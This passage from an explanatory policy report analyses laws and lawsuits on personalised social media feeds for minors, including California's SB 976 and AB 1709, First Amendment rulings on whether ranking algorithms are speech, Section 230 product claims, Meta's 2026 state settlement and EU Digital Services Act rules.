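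NetChoice calls the choice of feed "a family decision, not a state one" and says parents already have the tools to manage what their children see. This argument is much stronger against AB 1709 than against the consent laws, which leave the decision to parents and change only what happens if they do nothing. There is also reason to doubt that existing tools are good enough, since Accountable Tech's small test found that Instagram's default protections for teenagers failed on all five accounts.

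Supporters of the ban doubt that families can be expected to resist a product designed to hold a child's attention. When the California Senate passed AB 1709, Jim Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026), which co-sponsored the bill, said that social media companies had "engineered their products to hook children, and their own researchers proved it worked". The published internal research, including Meta's study of what teenagers saw, doesn't prove as much as he claimed.

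Common Sense Media has a stronger case when it praises New York for limiting late-night notifications that disrupt sleep. A notification at 2 a.m. can wake a child whatever it is about, and a 13-year-old seems to lose little by getting it in the morning instead. The case for restricting feeds relies more on uncertain evidence. That uncertainty seems acceptable for a default that a parent can reverse, but harder to justify for a rule with no exceptions.

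The critics' best practical argument is that restrictions may push young people elsewhere. ACLU California Action made this argument against the original account ban, citing UNICEF evidence that young people turn to workarounds or less regulated services when they lose access to the main ones. The amended law should cause less of this, since minors who keep their accounts and friends have less reason to leave. Some might still prefer a small app that ignores the law and has escaped notice.

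### Other states and Congress

Other states have more often restricted minors' accounts than the ranking of their feeds. Florida bars under-14s from having accounts on platforms with addictive features and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. Ohio requires parental consent for under-16s to open accounts on platforms that children are likely to use. Federal appeals courts have ruled in favour of both states, according to the Senate committee's analysis. These laws would keep a 13-year-old from seeing friends' posts in date order as well as a personalised feed.

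NetChoice is challenging several of the laws, including those in New York and Vermont (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). It has asked a federal judge to block New York's rules before they start on 25 January (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026). The next section covers the First Amendment arguments.

In Congress, the Kids Off Social Media Act comes closest to the state laws. It would ban accounts for children under 13 and bar platforms from using personal data to recommend posts to anyone under 17. Parents could not override the restriction on recommendations, which makes the bill more like AB 1709 than SB 976. Senators reintroduced it in January 2025 and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it in February, but Congress had not passed it by the end of the year.

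The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) takes the milder approach of letting minors opt out of personalised recommendations. The June 2026 text of a separate House package, H.R. 7757 (U.S. House, 2026), includes new limits on the collection and use of children's and teenagers' personal information, along with online safety education and a partnership to develop best practices. The data limits could affect feeds indirectly, because a recommender can't use viewing history that the platform isn't allowed to keep.

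## Is a personalised feed protected speech?

The First Amendment limits how American legislatures can regulate speech, so the state laws on feeds depend on whether a platform is speaking when its software picks posts for someone. If it isn't, a state can regulate personalised feeds much like any other product and needs only a rational reason. If it is, the state has to justify the restriction under a standard that depends on whether the rule targets the content of the speech. Courts have already placed parts of SB 976, California's 2024 act on addictive feeds, in all three categories: rules that don't restrict speech, rules that restrict it regardless of content, and rules that restrict it based on content.

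| How a court classifies a rule | What the state has to show | Example from SB 976 |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't restrict expression | A rational link to a legitimate aim | Limits on personalised feeds (in force) |
| It restricts expression, whatever the content (intermediate scrutiny) | An important interest, and a rule not much broader than necessary | Private accounts for minors by default (in force) |
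| It restricts expression because of its content (strict scrutiny) | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it | Hiding the number of likes from minors (blocked) |

The standard of review matters because the research on harm is uncertain. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and struck it down, partly because the state's studies showed correlation, not causation. Most studies of teenagers and social media have the same weakness, but they would satisfy a court that required only a rational basis for the law.

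### What the Supreme Court left open

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't worked out everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained how the First Amendment applied to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. When platforms use their own written standards to decide which posts to display and in what order, she wrote, "they are making expressive choices".

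Kagan relied on older cases in which a state had made someone carry another person's message. In 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from politicians they had criticised. It later ruled that California couldn't make a utility company put a third party's newsletter in its billing envelopes, and that Massachusetts couldn't make parade organisers include a group whose message they didn't want to convey. A platform that has to carry posts it considers hateful is in a similar position.

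A law like SB 976 doesn't make a platform carry anything. Kagan wrote in her fifth footnote that the Court was not dealing with feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", "without any regard to independent content standards". In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked about algorithms that just present "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like", and suggested that they might weaken the link between a feed and any human judgment.

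Neither passage says that such feeds lack protection. The footnote's wording is also narrow, since every large platform applies some content standards. Both sides in the California cases therefore cite *Moody*, the companies for what Kagan wrote about Facebook's feed as a whole and California for the footnote.

### The Ninth Circuit's spectrum

The trade group NetChoice sued over SB 976 in 2024. The district court left the feed restrictions in place, and the case went to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia supported the law, including Texas and Utah as well as New York and Illinois. At the hearing in April 2025, Judge Ryan Nelson worried about "an entire generation" of children facing addictive social media, according to Bloomberg Law.

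Nelson's opinion from that September is more cautious and places feeds on a spectrum. At one end, an algorithm that promotes the platform's own message, much as a newspaper's editors do, is probably protected, while at the other, one that merely gives users what they appear to want "probably is not expressive". The more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the closer it is to the protected end. A feed's position depends on how it works, so the court needed facts about each one.

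NetChoice hadn't supplied enough facts about its members' platforms. It has over a hundred members, but it named only six platforms that it thought the act covered and described how just three of them work. The court held that the companies would have to take part in the case themselves if they wanted a ruling on their own feeds.

NetChoice had also asked the court to block the feed restrictions for everyone, which is even harder to win. A challenger has to show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. If SB 976 reached 1,000 services and violated the rights of six, the court would need to know how the law affected the other 994. Nelson wondered whether those included ESPN, Airbnb and chess.com. He conceded that challengers may not realistically be able to meet this test under current doctrine.

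The Ninth Circuit newly blocked only one provision of SB 976, the rule on like counts. The rule let a platform show a minor a post, and presumably say that other people had reacted to it, but not say how many. Whether the platform broke the law therefore depended on what it told the minor, which made the rule content-based. It failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged voluntary filters or educated parents instead. For now, the state can restrict personalised feeds for minors but not the display of like counts.

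The requirement that minors' accounts be private by default survived because it applies to every post, regardless of content. The court reasoned that minors with private accounts can't shape their habits to please a worldwide audience, which "logically serves" their mental health, and it didn't require a study to prove this. Nelson also rejected the claim that SB 976 as a whole is content-based. So even if a later court finds that personalised feeds are speech, the restrictions might face only intermediate scrutiny, and California would have a reasonable chance of defending them.

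In *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, EPIC, the privacy group on California's side, welcomed the demand for facts and argued that making the industry "show its work" would expose flaws in its case. Meta then sued in its own name, citing the ruling as its reason in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed on 13 November. TikTok and Google brought similar cases.

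### Judge Davila's order

Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused on 5 August 2026 to block the feed restrictions. Each company had to show that its feed expressed something, and they described their messages in similar terms. TikTok said its message was that a video fits its values and "we think you will find it informative and/or entertaining". YouTube said its message was that users will probably find the videos interesting and enriching. Meta said its message was that its services reflect users' interests and preferences.

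Davila didn't accept that the companies were speaking through their feeds. A model uses a user's history and other data about her to predict what will keep her engaged, and the company adopts the prediction without deciding for itself that a video is interesting. He called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

Davila adopted a test that California's lawyers had suggested at the hearing. Under this test, a platform in effect tells a user, "We are showing you ____ because we think you'll find it interesting," and exercises editorial judgment by filling in the blank. Meta's staff fill it in with "nudity" when they ban nudity. But when Meta's recommender picks videos for a 15-year-old, a formula fills in the blank from her data, and nobody at Meta decides whether the word is "football" or "dieting".

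The companies replied that people are involved throughout, since staff choose the system's goals, build it and monitor it. Davila answered that human involvement can't turn something that expresses nothing into a message. In his view, choosing to maximise engagement was not an expressive act on its own.

The companies also argued that moderation and personalisation are parts of one process. Davila used their own declarations to separate the two. Moderation comes first, applying written rules to remove or demote posts that the company thinks are bad, and has what he called a "moral valence". Personalisation then works on the remaining posts without making that kind of judgment. In his example, YouTube shows a user a series of cat videos, but not because its leaders think cats are good animals. Promoting cats on principle would annoy some users and defeat the company's aim of satisfying them.

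SB 976 exempts moderation, so the companies can keep removing content they dislike. That distinguishes the act from the laws in *Moody* and the newspaper case. Davila also rejected Meta's claim that the act burdens its right to distribute protected speech, because the claim assumed that the personalised selection was protected.

The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could show the provisions are unconstitutional. For now, California may enforce the ban on showing children personalised feeds without a parent's consent. It may also enforce two default settings for parents, one of which limits a child's time on such feeds to an hour a day.

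### Are the engineers editors?

In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights, Users’ Interests*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) argues that a platform makes an editorial choice when its programmers decide to show people what is likely to interest them. He also objects to making protection depend on moral judgment, which would protect a company's decision that a post is bad but not its decision that a post will interest somebody.

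Calvert has a point, because a newspaper that fills its front page with whatever its readers clicked on yesterday keeps its free-speech rights even if its editor has no moral view of the stories. In the parade case, which Davila quotes, the Supreme Court said that speech doesn't need "a narrow, succinctly articulable message" to be protected.

Davila could answer that each group in a parade contributes to a common theme, while a feed of cats, football and dieting has none. In the parade case, the Supreme Court itself contrasted a parade with the unrelated programmes on a cable network. But this contrast gives California only limited help, because the Court held in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) that cable operators have First Amendment rights, and it applied intermediate scrutiny to a rule that made them carry local stations. A court could treat feeds in the same way.

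The value function, which weights the predicted responses, is the best evidence of editorial choice. In the invented example from the first section, raising the weight of a comment from 5 to 15 moved a friend's photo above a stranger's dieting video. Somebody had to decide that a comment should count for that much more than watching to the end. An editor who prefers stories that get people talking makes a similar decision, so it seems wrong to treat the weighting as only a calculation.

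EPIC's *Brief of Electronic Privacy Information Center and Law & Technology Scholars* (2026), which Davila cites, replies that such systems "evaluate users, not messages". EPIC and the 18 scholars who joined the brief accept that moderation can be expressive. But they argue that the goal people give these systems, increasing use of the platform, expresses nothing, and that the algorithm, rather than a person, determines which posts serve that goal.

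That reply works well against a platform whose only goal is to keep people on it longer. It is weaker if the goal includes a view about what is worth seeing, such as Meta's prediction of whether a user will find a post worth their time. The Ninth Circuit treated human editorial directions as a matter of degree. Davila's order allows little room for degrees, and that could well be the reason if he is reversed on appeal.

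Opacity makes the companies' position harder to prove. Justice Samuel Alito, in a separate opinion in *Moody* that Nelson quotes, repeated the observation that researchers often don't understand why AI systems decide as they do. An editor can explain why a story is on the front page, but a company that can't explain why its model recommended a particular video will struggle to show that the recommendation expressed the company's opinion. Davila's reasoning doesn't depend on opacity, though, and would apply equally to a simple formula that anyone could read, if the formula only predicted what a user would watch.

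The companies also relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to target their sales pitches. Davila agreed that data about an audience can make a message more persuasive, but held that these feeds had no message to tailor. Oddly, this reasoning gives a better claim to protection to a platform that uses a girl's history to find the posts most likely to win her over to its owner's politics than to one that uses it to find running videos she will enjoy. Many parents would worry more about the first platform.

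### Separating moderation from ranking

Meta told the court that there is "no material distinction" under the First Amendment between algorithms that moderate and those that personalise. Calvert similarly argues that the feeds "inextricably blend" the two. Published accounts of these systems partly support this view, because platforms demote posts as well as removing them, and a demotion takes effect in the ranking.

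Suppose the platform in the example halves the score of every dieting video shown to a minor. The video's score falls from 0.88 to 0.44, so the friend's photo, with 0.75, moves to the top. That order reflects both a prediction about the girl and the company's view of dieting videos, and nobody looking at the feed could tell which mattered more.

But California doesn't need to separate the two in the finished feed, because SB 976 restricts the data used to build it. The platform can drop the girl's history and still express its opinion of dieting videos by halving their scores in a list ranked by national popularity. This seems a better defence of the law than Davila's division into stages, which doesn't fit demotion well.

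The defence fails where the moderation is personalised. TikTok says it breaks up runs of videos on subjects such as extreme dieting. If it did this for one girl because of what she had watched, it would be using her history to choose posts, which the act seems to forbid without a parent's consent. Davila noted that the companies may still use a signal that someone is a minor to keep a feed suitable for her age. That allows rules for all 15-year-olds, but not a decision that one girl has seen enough videos about dieting. She would need that protection less if her feed had never been personalised to show her such videos, but the act would still prevent the company from making a judgment about content.

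Meta also argued that footnote 5 can't apply to Facebook, because Facebook's feed has independent content standards. The footnote's literal wording supports Meta. Davila replied that one moderation decision doesn't make everything else in a feed expressive. Otherwise a platform could protect any design by adding a single rule against nudity.

### Can a mirror steer?

California has to argue that feeds convey no message but still have powerful effects. In its brief to the Ninth Circuit, the state calls them "habit-forming, addictive" and says they cause "an array of harms to children", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). It is fair to ask how a feed could do so much damage if it only shows a girl what she already likes.

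Part of the answer is that a product can influence people without expressing anything. Slot machines can keep people gambling for hours without conveying a message, and states regulate how they pay out. A feed could respond accurately each time a girl pauses on a dieting video and still harm her, because what holds her attention isn't always what she would choose to see.

Still, "mirror" is a poor description of these systems, because a feed magnifies some of what a person does, ignores the rest, and changes what she does next. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, X's ranked feed seems to have led people to follow conservative activists. X also adjusts scores for reasons unrelated to the viewer's interests; for example, it gives new authors a bonus.

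The distortion isn't necessarily speech. If nobody at X meant to favour conservative activists, the effect was a by-product, and it would be strange to call it X's opinion. X's claim to protection is stronger if somebody did mean to, because the effect then looks more like an editorial line. Davila's ruling doesn't depend on the feed being a mirror, because his main point was that the companies hadn't shown that their feeds expressed a message, and a feed can steer people without expressing one.

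The more companies insist that a feed reflects their own judgment, the harder it is for them to say that a teenager sees dieting videos simply because she asked for them.

### What minors have a right to receive

Young people have First Amendment rights of their own, including a right to receive information. NetChoice claimed broadly in the earlier case that minors "have the First Amendment right to access personalized feeds on social media" (MediaPost's *Big Tech v. California Social Media Recommendations*). *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes a brief that EFF, the digital rights group, filed in the current appeal with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. The groups argue that SB 976 stops teenagers from using the internet to its full potential. This argument doesn't depend on whether the platform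 is speaking, because the videos are other people's speech and mostly lawful.

Davila answered that the act does not remove any content. A minor can still search for any video, and Nelson had already noted that she can also follow its creator. The companies had cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down restrictions on sexually explicit cable channels. Most cable operators had responded to those restrictions by taking the programmes off the air for two thirds of the day, but SB 976 has no such effect.

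Davila's treatment of *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) is less convincing. The Supreme Court held in that case that a state couldn't punish a man for having obscene films at home. Davila distinguished it partly because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity. But if the right to receive information covers even such films, it is hard to see why it should protect lawful running videos less.

Search is also an imperfect substitute on a site as large as YouTube. A girl who has never heard of the steeplechase won't search for it, and a boy who is unsure about his sexuality may not know what to type, or may be afraid to. Lists of popular videos and recommendations from friends would help the girl more than the boy. Having to rely on these substitutes burdens minors, though far less than losing access to the videos would.

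California can also argue that SB 976 lets parents restore the personalised feed. *Brown* suggests that this won't be enough, because the law the Court struck down there also let parents buy violent games for their children. However, that law singled out games for their violence, whereas SB 976 applies to feeds whether they show cat videos or political speeches.

No teenager is a party to these cases. When NetChoice raised users' interests against the act's age checks in 2025, the Ninth Circuit said users would have to bring their own challenge. A 16-year-old might make a better plaintiff than Meta if she could describe what she had found through recommendations and couldn't find without them.

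### The appeal and the new lawsuits

The companies appealed and asked Davila to suspend the feed restrictions in the meantime. He refused on 21 August, finding they hadn't shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, had paused the whole act during NetChoice's earlier appeal.

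The companies made their case to the Ninth Circuit on 10 September (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026), and California filed its answer on 6 October. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet. It could agree with Davila that the feeds express nothing, or find that some of them are expressive and ask whether the restriction is justified. California has prepared for the second outcome. In the earlier case, it argued that the law protects children's health "while focusing narrowly on features that cause children and teens harm" (MediaPost's *Advocacy Groups Blast California Restrictions On Recommendations*).

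On 4 November, Meta, Google and TikTok filed separate federal lawsuits against AB 1709, California's stricter law for under-16s, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sunny K S reports in *Can Teens Keep Instagram Without the Algorithm?* that California Attorney General Rob Bonta was reviewing the suits and would defend the law. EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* says the suits mostly repeat arguments that Davila rejected in August.

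That may be right for feeds. If picking videos for a 15-year-old isn't speech, the lack of a parental waiver doesn't make a law against it unconstitutional. Autoplay, which AB 1709 also restricts, seems even less expressive than ranking.

But AB 1709 is more vulnerable if a court decides that feeds are speech. Under strict scrutiny, the companies could cite SB 976 as proof that California has a less restrictive option, parental consent. AB 1709 also requires platforms to delete an under-16's account if they don't switch off its restricted features. A child who lost her account could no longer post or follow friends, which burdens speech much more directly than losing recommendations. California would answer that the platform, not the state, chose to delete the account.

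In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit took the opposite view from Davila on whether TikTok's main feed is expressive. The case concerned the death of a ten-year-old girl after TikTok's For You feed showed her a video of a choking "challenge". Relying on *Moody*, the court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expressive activity. This helped her mother's lawsuit, because Section 230 shields platforms only from liability for other people's speech (the next section explains what followed). The ruling doesn't directly contradict Davila's, because the Third Circuit wasn't deciding whether a state may restrict such a feed.

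A state can win even if its law restricts speech. In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce its limits on minors' accounts during an appeal, because it found that the law would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. Federal courts in New York don't have to follow any of these rulings. NetChoice has asked a judge there to block the state's feed rules before 25 January, so that judge could be the next to decide whether a personalised feed is speech.

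## What have lawsuits over young users changed?

Families, school districts and states sued platforms over harm to young users, at the same time as platforms were challenging state laws on feeds in court. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta. In August, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion, shared among nearly every state, and to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. The changes include time limits and a night-time block, but teenagers' feeds on both apps are still personalised by default.

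### The feed as a product

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a stranger's video teaches a 15-year-old to starve herself, her parents can sue the stranger but usually not the app that carried it. Lawyers have therefore looked for claims that don't depend on who made the posts.

Some plaintiffs argue that an app is a defective product. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling. Three young men had died in a car that reached more than 100 miles an hour, and the parents of two of them argued that the filter encouraged speeding. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because Snap had built the filter and the claim didn't depend on anything a user had posted.

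Claims about feeds are harder to bring because feeds consist of other people's posts. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits over young users, ruled on each alleged defect separately. She allowed claims about appearance-altering filters and weak parental controls, but held that Section 230 barred claims that the companies should have limited the length of sessions, blocked use at night or stopped using algorithms to promote addictive engagement, because those changes would have affected how they published users' posts. The families could still argue that the companies should have warned them about these features.

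Claims of deception are easier to bring because they concern a company's own public statements. In a 2024 order published by FindLaw, the court let much of the states' consumer-protection case against Meta go ahead, including the allegation of a "yearslong public campaign of deception" about the risks to minors. A state making this claim has to prove that Meta misled people about the feed, not that the feed was defective. But a company can fix a deception by telling the truth, without changing the feed.

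### Whose speech is a recommendation?

In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the Third Circuit opened a more direct route around Section 230 by treating TikTok's recommendation of a choking video to a ten-year-old as the company's own speech. The court noted that the answer might have been different if she had found the video through a search. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether TikTok was to blame for her death.

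Five months later, in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result. M.P.'s father was one of nine people murdered at a Black church in Charleston in 2015. She argued that Facebook's algorithm was a defective product that had radicalised the killer by showing him racist material. The court answered that publishers have always chosen and arranged other people's material, and that using an algorithm doesn't change the nature of the task. Her claim therefore treated Facebook as a publisher, which Section 230 forbids.

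The Fourth Circuit's reading fits the history of the statute better. Congress was responding partly to a 1995 New York ruling that Prodigy, an early online service, was legally the publisher of its users' messages because it moderated them. If choosing posts made them the platform's own speech, a platform that took more care over its feed would again take on more liability. Still, a recommendation can be a statement separate from the video it recommends, and only TikTok recommended the video to the girl.

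The companies' defence against regulation makes lawsuits harder for them to defend. A parent suing over a recommendation could quote TikTok's argument to Judge Davila that its recommendations carry a message from the company. The company could reply that a newspaper exercises free-speech rights when it picks which readers' letters to print, and that Section 230 exists to spare online publishers the liability that newspapers face for those letters. That position is consistent, but it gives the company an editor's free-speech rights without the legal responsibility, and judges may find it hard to accept when a child has died.

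States have the reverse problem, because California's argument that feeds express nothing would weaken claims that rely on *Anderson*. Product claims avoid the conflict because a feed can be badly designed whether or not it is speech. Until the Supreme Court takes up the question it left open in *Gonzalez*, the strength of a claim about recommendations will depend partly on where the family sues.

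### The 2026 trials

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts the woman saw. The jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the danger, and it put 70 percent of the responsibility on Meta. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owed $4.2 million of the total and YouTube $1.8 million.

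In June, the trial judge rejected the companies' request to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The companies appealed in July (NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026)). The $6 million verdict is trivial for either company, but the case was a bellwether, a test that helps both sides value thousands of similar claims, and 2,000 verdicts of the same size would cost $12 billion.

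It is harder to draw conclusions about ranking from this verdict. The jurors considered recommendations together with features such as autoplay and notifications, and had to decide only whether the design had probably contributed to one woman's problems, which is an easier question than whether ranking harms teenagers in general. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) warned against celebrating too quickly, while calling Meta "a terrible company". One reason for caution is that design and content are hard to separate, since autoplay would hold nobody's attention if every video were dull. An appeals court could decide that a claim about the design was really a claim about the videos.

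No second Los Angeles verdict followed that summer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* that a Florida teenager dropped his lawsuit against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law and set penalties of $375 million. A judgment of nearly $1 billion followed in August, according to EPIC. Much of that case concerned adults who used Meta's services to find and exploit children, so the judgment is weaker evidence about feeds than its size might suggest. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the state had also won a ban on romantic and sexualised AI chatbot conversations with minors, which the later national settlement lacks.

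### What Meta agreed to

The states' trial against Meta began in Oakland on 18 August, before Gonzalez Rogers. The states alleged that Meta had misled the public about the risks of its services, used features that induce compulsive use in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without parental consent (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). The two sides settled on 26 August, and Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day after pressing the lawyers on its details (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

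The terms cover users under 18 on Facebook and Instagram. The table shows the settings a 15-year-old will start with, as Meta (2026) and Calvert describe them.

| Feature | Starting setting | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time on the two apps | Two hours in total | A parent |
| Use between midnight and 6 a.m. | Blocked | A parent |
| Notifications in school hours | Muted | A parent |
| Numbers of likes and reactions | Hidden | A parent |
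| Autoplay | On | The teenager, or a parent |
| Personalised ranking | On | The teenager, or a parent |

Direct messages are exempt from the first three restrictions, so teenagers who have used up their two hours can still message friends. Teenagers will also get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours and may not make misleading claims about its safety features.

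Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) reports that Meta has four months from the date the settlement takes effect to offer the non-personalised feed, six months to make most other changes and a year to introduce the main age checks. If the deadlines run from the judge's approval, the feed is due in late December 2026 and the last of the age checks in late August 2027. It is too early to know whether the settlement has improved anything for teenagers.

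An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance every year for five years and report to the states. California says the auditor will have broad access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The audits should show whether the night block works on accounts Meta has identified as belonging to teenagers. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, wants outsiders to examine the systems that decide who is a child, because a 14-year-old whom Meta takes for an adult gets none of the protections. The settlement does set targets for how often the age checks mistake a minor for an adult, with regular outside audits.

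Meta could also pass every audit without helping young users. Girls might, for example, see as many dieting videos as before. The settlement creates a research foundation that could study this, using data from users who agree to share it.

### Why the total is $17 billion or $18 billion

Meta's total of about $18 billion includes two settlements. Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories made a joint deal worth up to $17.1 billion, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026). Texas made a separate agreement, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains, and Reuters puts Texas's share at $1 billion.

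Meta is guaranteed to pay only about $12.7 billion of this, spread over ten years. That is roughly $1.3 billion a year, less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. The four states whose consumer-protection claims were on trial had sought about $200 billion in penalties.

Half of the other $5.3 billion from Meta depends on YouTube and half on TikTok. Meta will pay each half only if that company adopts a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and pays the states $5.3 billion itself. If both companies agreed, the states would receive almost $16 billion more, which gives their attorneys general a strong reason to pursue both. Calvert thinks the two companies might settle to avoid being sued themselves. They also have a reason to refuse, because young users who reach their limit on Instagram can switch to TikTok.

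Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, made the same point, saying the framework "will only work if all our peers join us". This is partly self-serving, since Meta would like its rivals to face the same limits, but the worry that teenagers will switch apps is reasonable. If its rivals join, Meta's daily limit becomes one hour per app and its night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose half of her daily allowance, while one who splits her time evenly between Instagram and Facebook would lose none. If they don't join, Meta's time limit and night block are guaranteed for only five years, although most other terms last ten.

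### The feed inside the two hours

The Meta settlement does much more to limit how long teenagers use the apps than to change what the apps recommend. Its two-hour daily limit still allows 240 videos of 30 seconds each. If a fifth of them were about dieting, a girl could watch 48 dieting videos a day without breaking any limit. In *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026), former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar compares the limit to rationing alcohol or cigarettes. He also objects that the agreement lets Meta define harm, though he thinks its rules on age checks are reasonably good because they include targets and independent testing.

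Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said he was disappointed that the deal "does not turn off by default recommendation algorithms". At the trial, a lawyer for the states questioned Adam Mosseri about Instagram's "take a break" prompts, which very few teenagers used until Meta turned them on by default. The non-personalised feed could easily see similarly low use, although Meta will remind teenagers that it exists and parents can require it.

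California's SB 976 still requires a parent's consent for a personalised feed, regardless of what the settlement allows. In states without such a law, the settlement lets teenagers choose their feed but does not protect those who never make a choice.

### Lawsuits as a way to make policy

Lawsuits have been unusually good at getting information out of companies. In discovery, the stage before a trial when each side must give the other relevant evidence, the states obtained internal research and messages that Meta did not want to publish. According to EPIC, the states relied heavily on that material. A transparency law might take years to bring out as much information. But the settlement ended the trial in its second week, before Mark Zuckerberg could testify (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

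A settlement can also impose limits that a legislature could not. The Ninth Circuit blocked California's rule on like counts, but a year later Meta agreed to hide them in a settlement with the state. Gonzalez Rogers had held that Section 230 barred families from suing over the lack of time limits and night blocks, and Meta has now agreed to add both. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan describes the settlement as a framework that lawmakers had long sought but could not require.

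Calvert reports two complaints from critics of the deal. One is that the government is using a lawsuit to get what the First Amendment would stop it from enacting. The other is that the deal amounts to regulatory capture, in which a powerful company shapes the rules for its whole industry. The first complaint isn't decisive, because a company is free to give up some of its own rights to end a lawsuit. The second has more force, because Meta helped write terms that it now wants its rivals to adopt, and neither those rivals nor any teenagers were parties to the case.

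The terms bind only Meta, and only in states that have signed. Meta's list of participants includes every state except New Mexico and Florida, which sued Meta separately in 2023, so a 15-year-old in Miami has no guarantee of the two-hour limit. The attorneys general would have to sue or negotiate with each other company in turn, whereas a law can cover every platform in a state, including ones that don't exist yet.

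Settlements also leave legal questions undecided. Because Meta admitted nothing and the Oakland jury never reached a verdict, no appeals court will use the states' case to decide whether a feed can be a defective product. The court hearing the Los Angeles appeal could decide that instead. If the companies win that appeal on Section 230 grounds, YouTube and TikTok will have less reason to pay billions of dollars to avoid a trial.

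## How do Europe and Australia regulate young users' feeds?

European regulators can challenge how platforms rank content, which the American settlement with Meta mostly left unchanged. In November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of letting its recommender draw users into long runs of videos about sadness and body image. A law that the Commission proposed in September would stop platforms from using viewing time to rank minors' feeds by default. Australia has a simpler rule, which bars under-16s from having accounts on the main platforms.

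### Risk duties under the Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess their risks every year, taking their recommender systems into account. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender. The DSA doesn't ban any type of feed, and the company chooses the measures. If they fall short, the Commission can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

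Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers all but the smallest platforms and requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. That is vague, so in July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) cites recommended measures such as making minors' accounts private by default and adapting recommenders to reduce minors' exposure to harmful content. The guidelines also advise platforms to prioritize explicit signals, such as a request to see less of a topic, over signals from what a child watches or clicks. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a platform can argue that other measures protect minors just as well.

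Under Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests. A TikTok user who chooses this version gets videos that are popular locally and around the world. Users of every age have this option, but a 15-year-old's feed stays personalised unless she switches.

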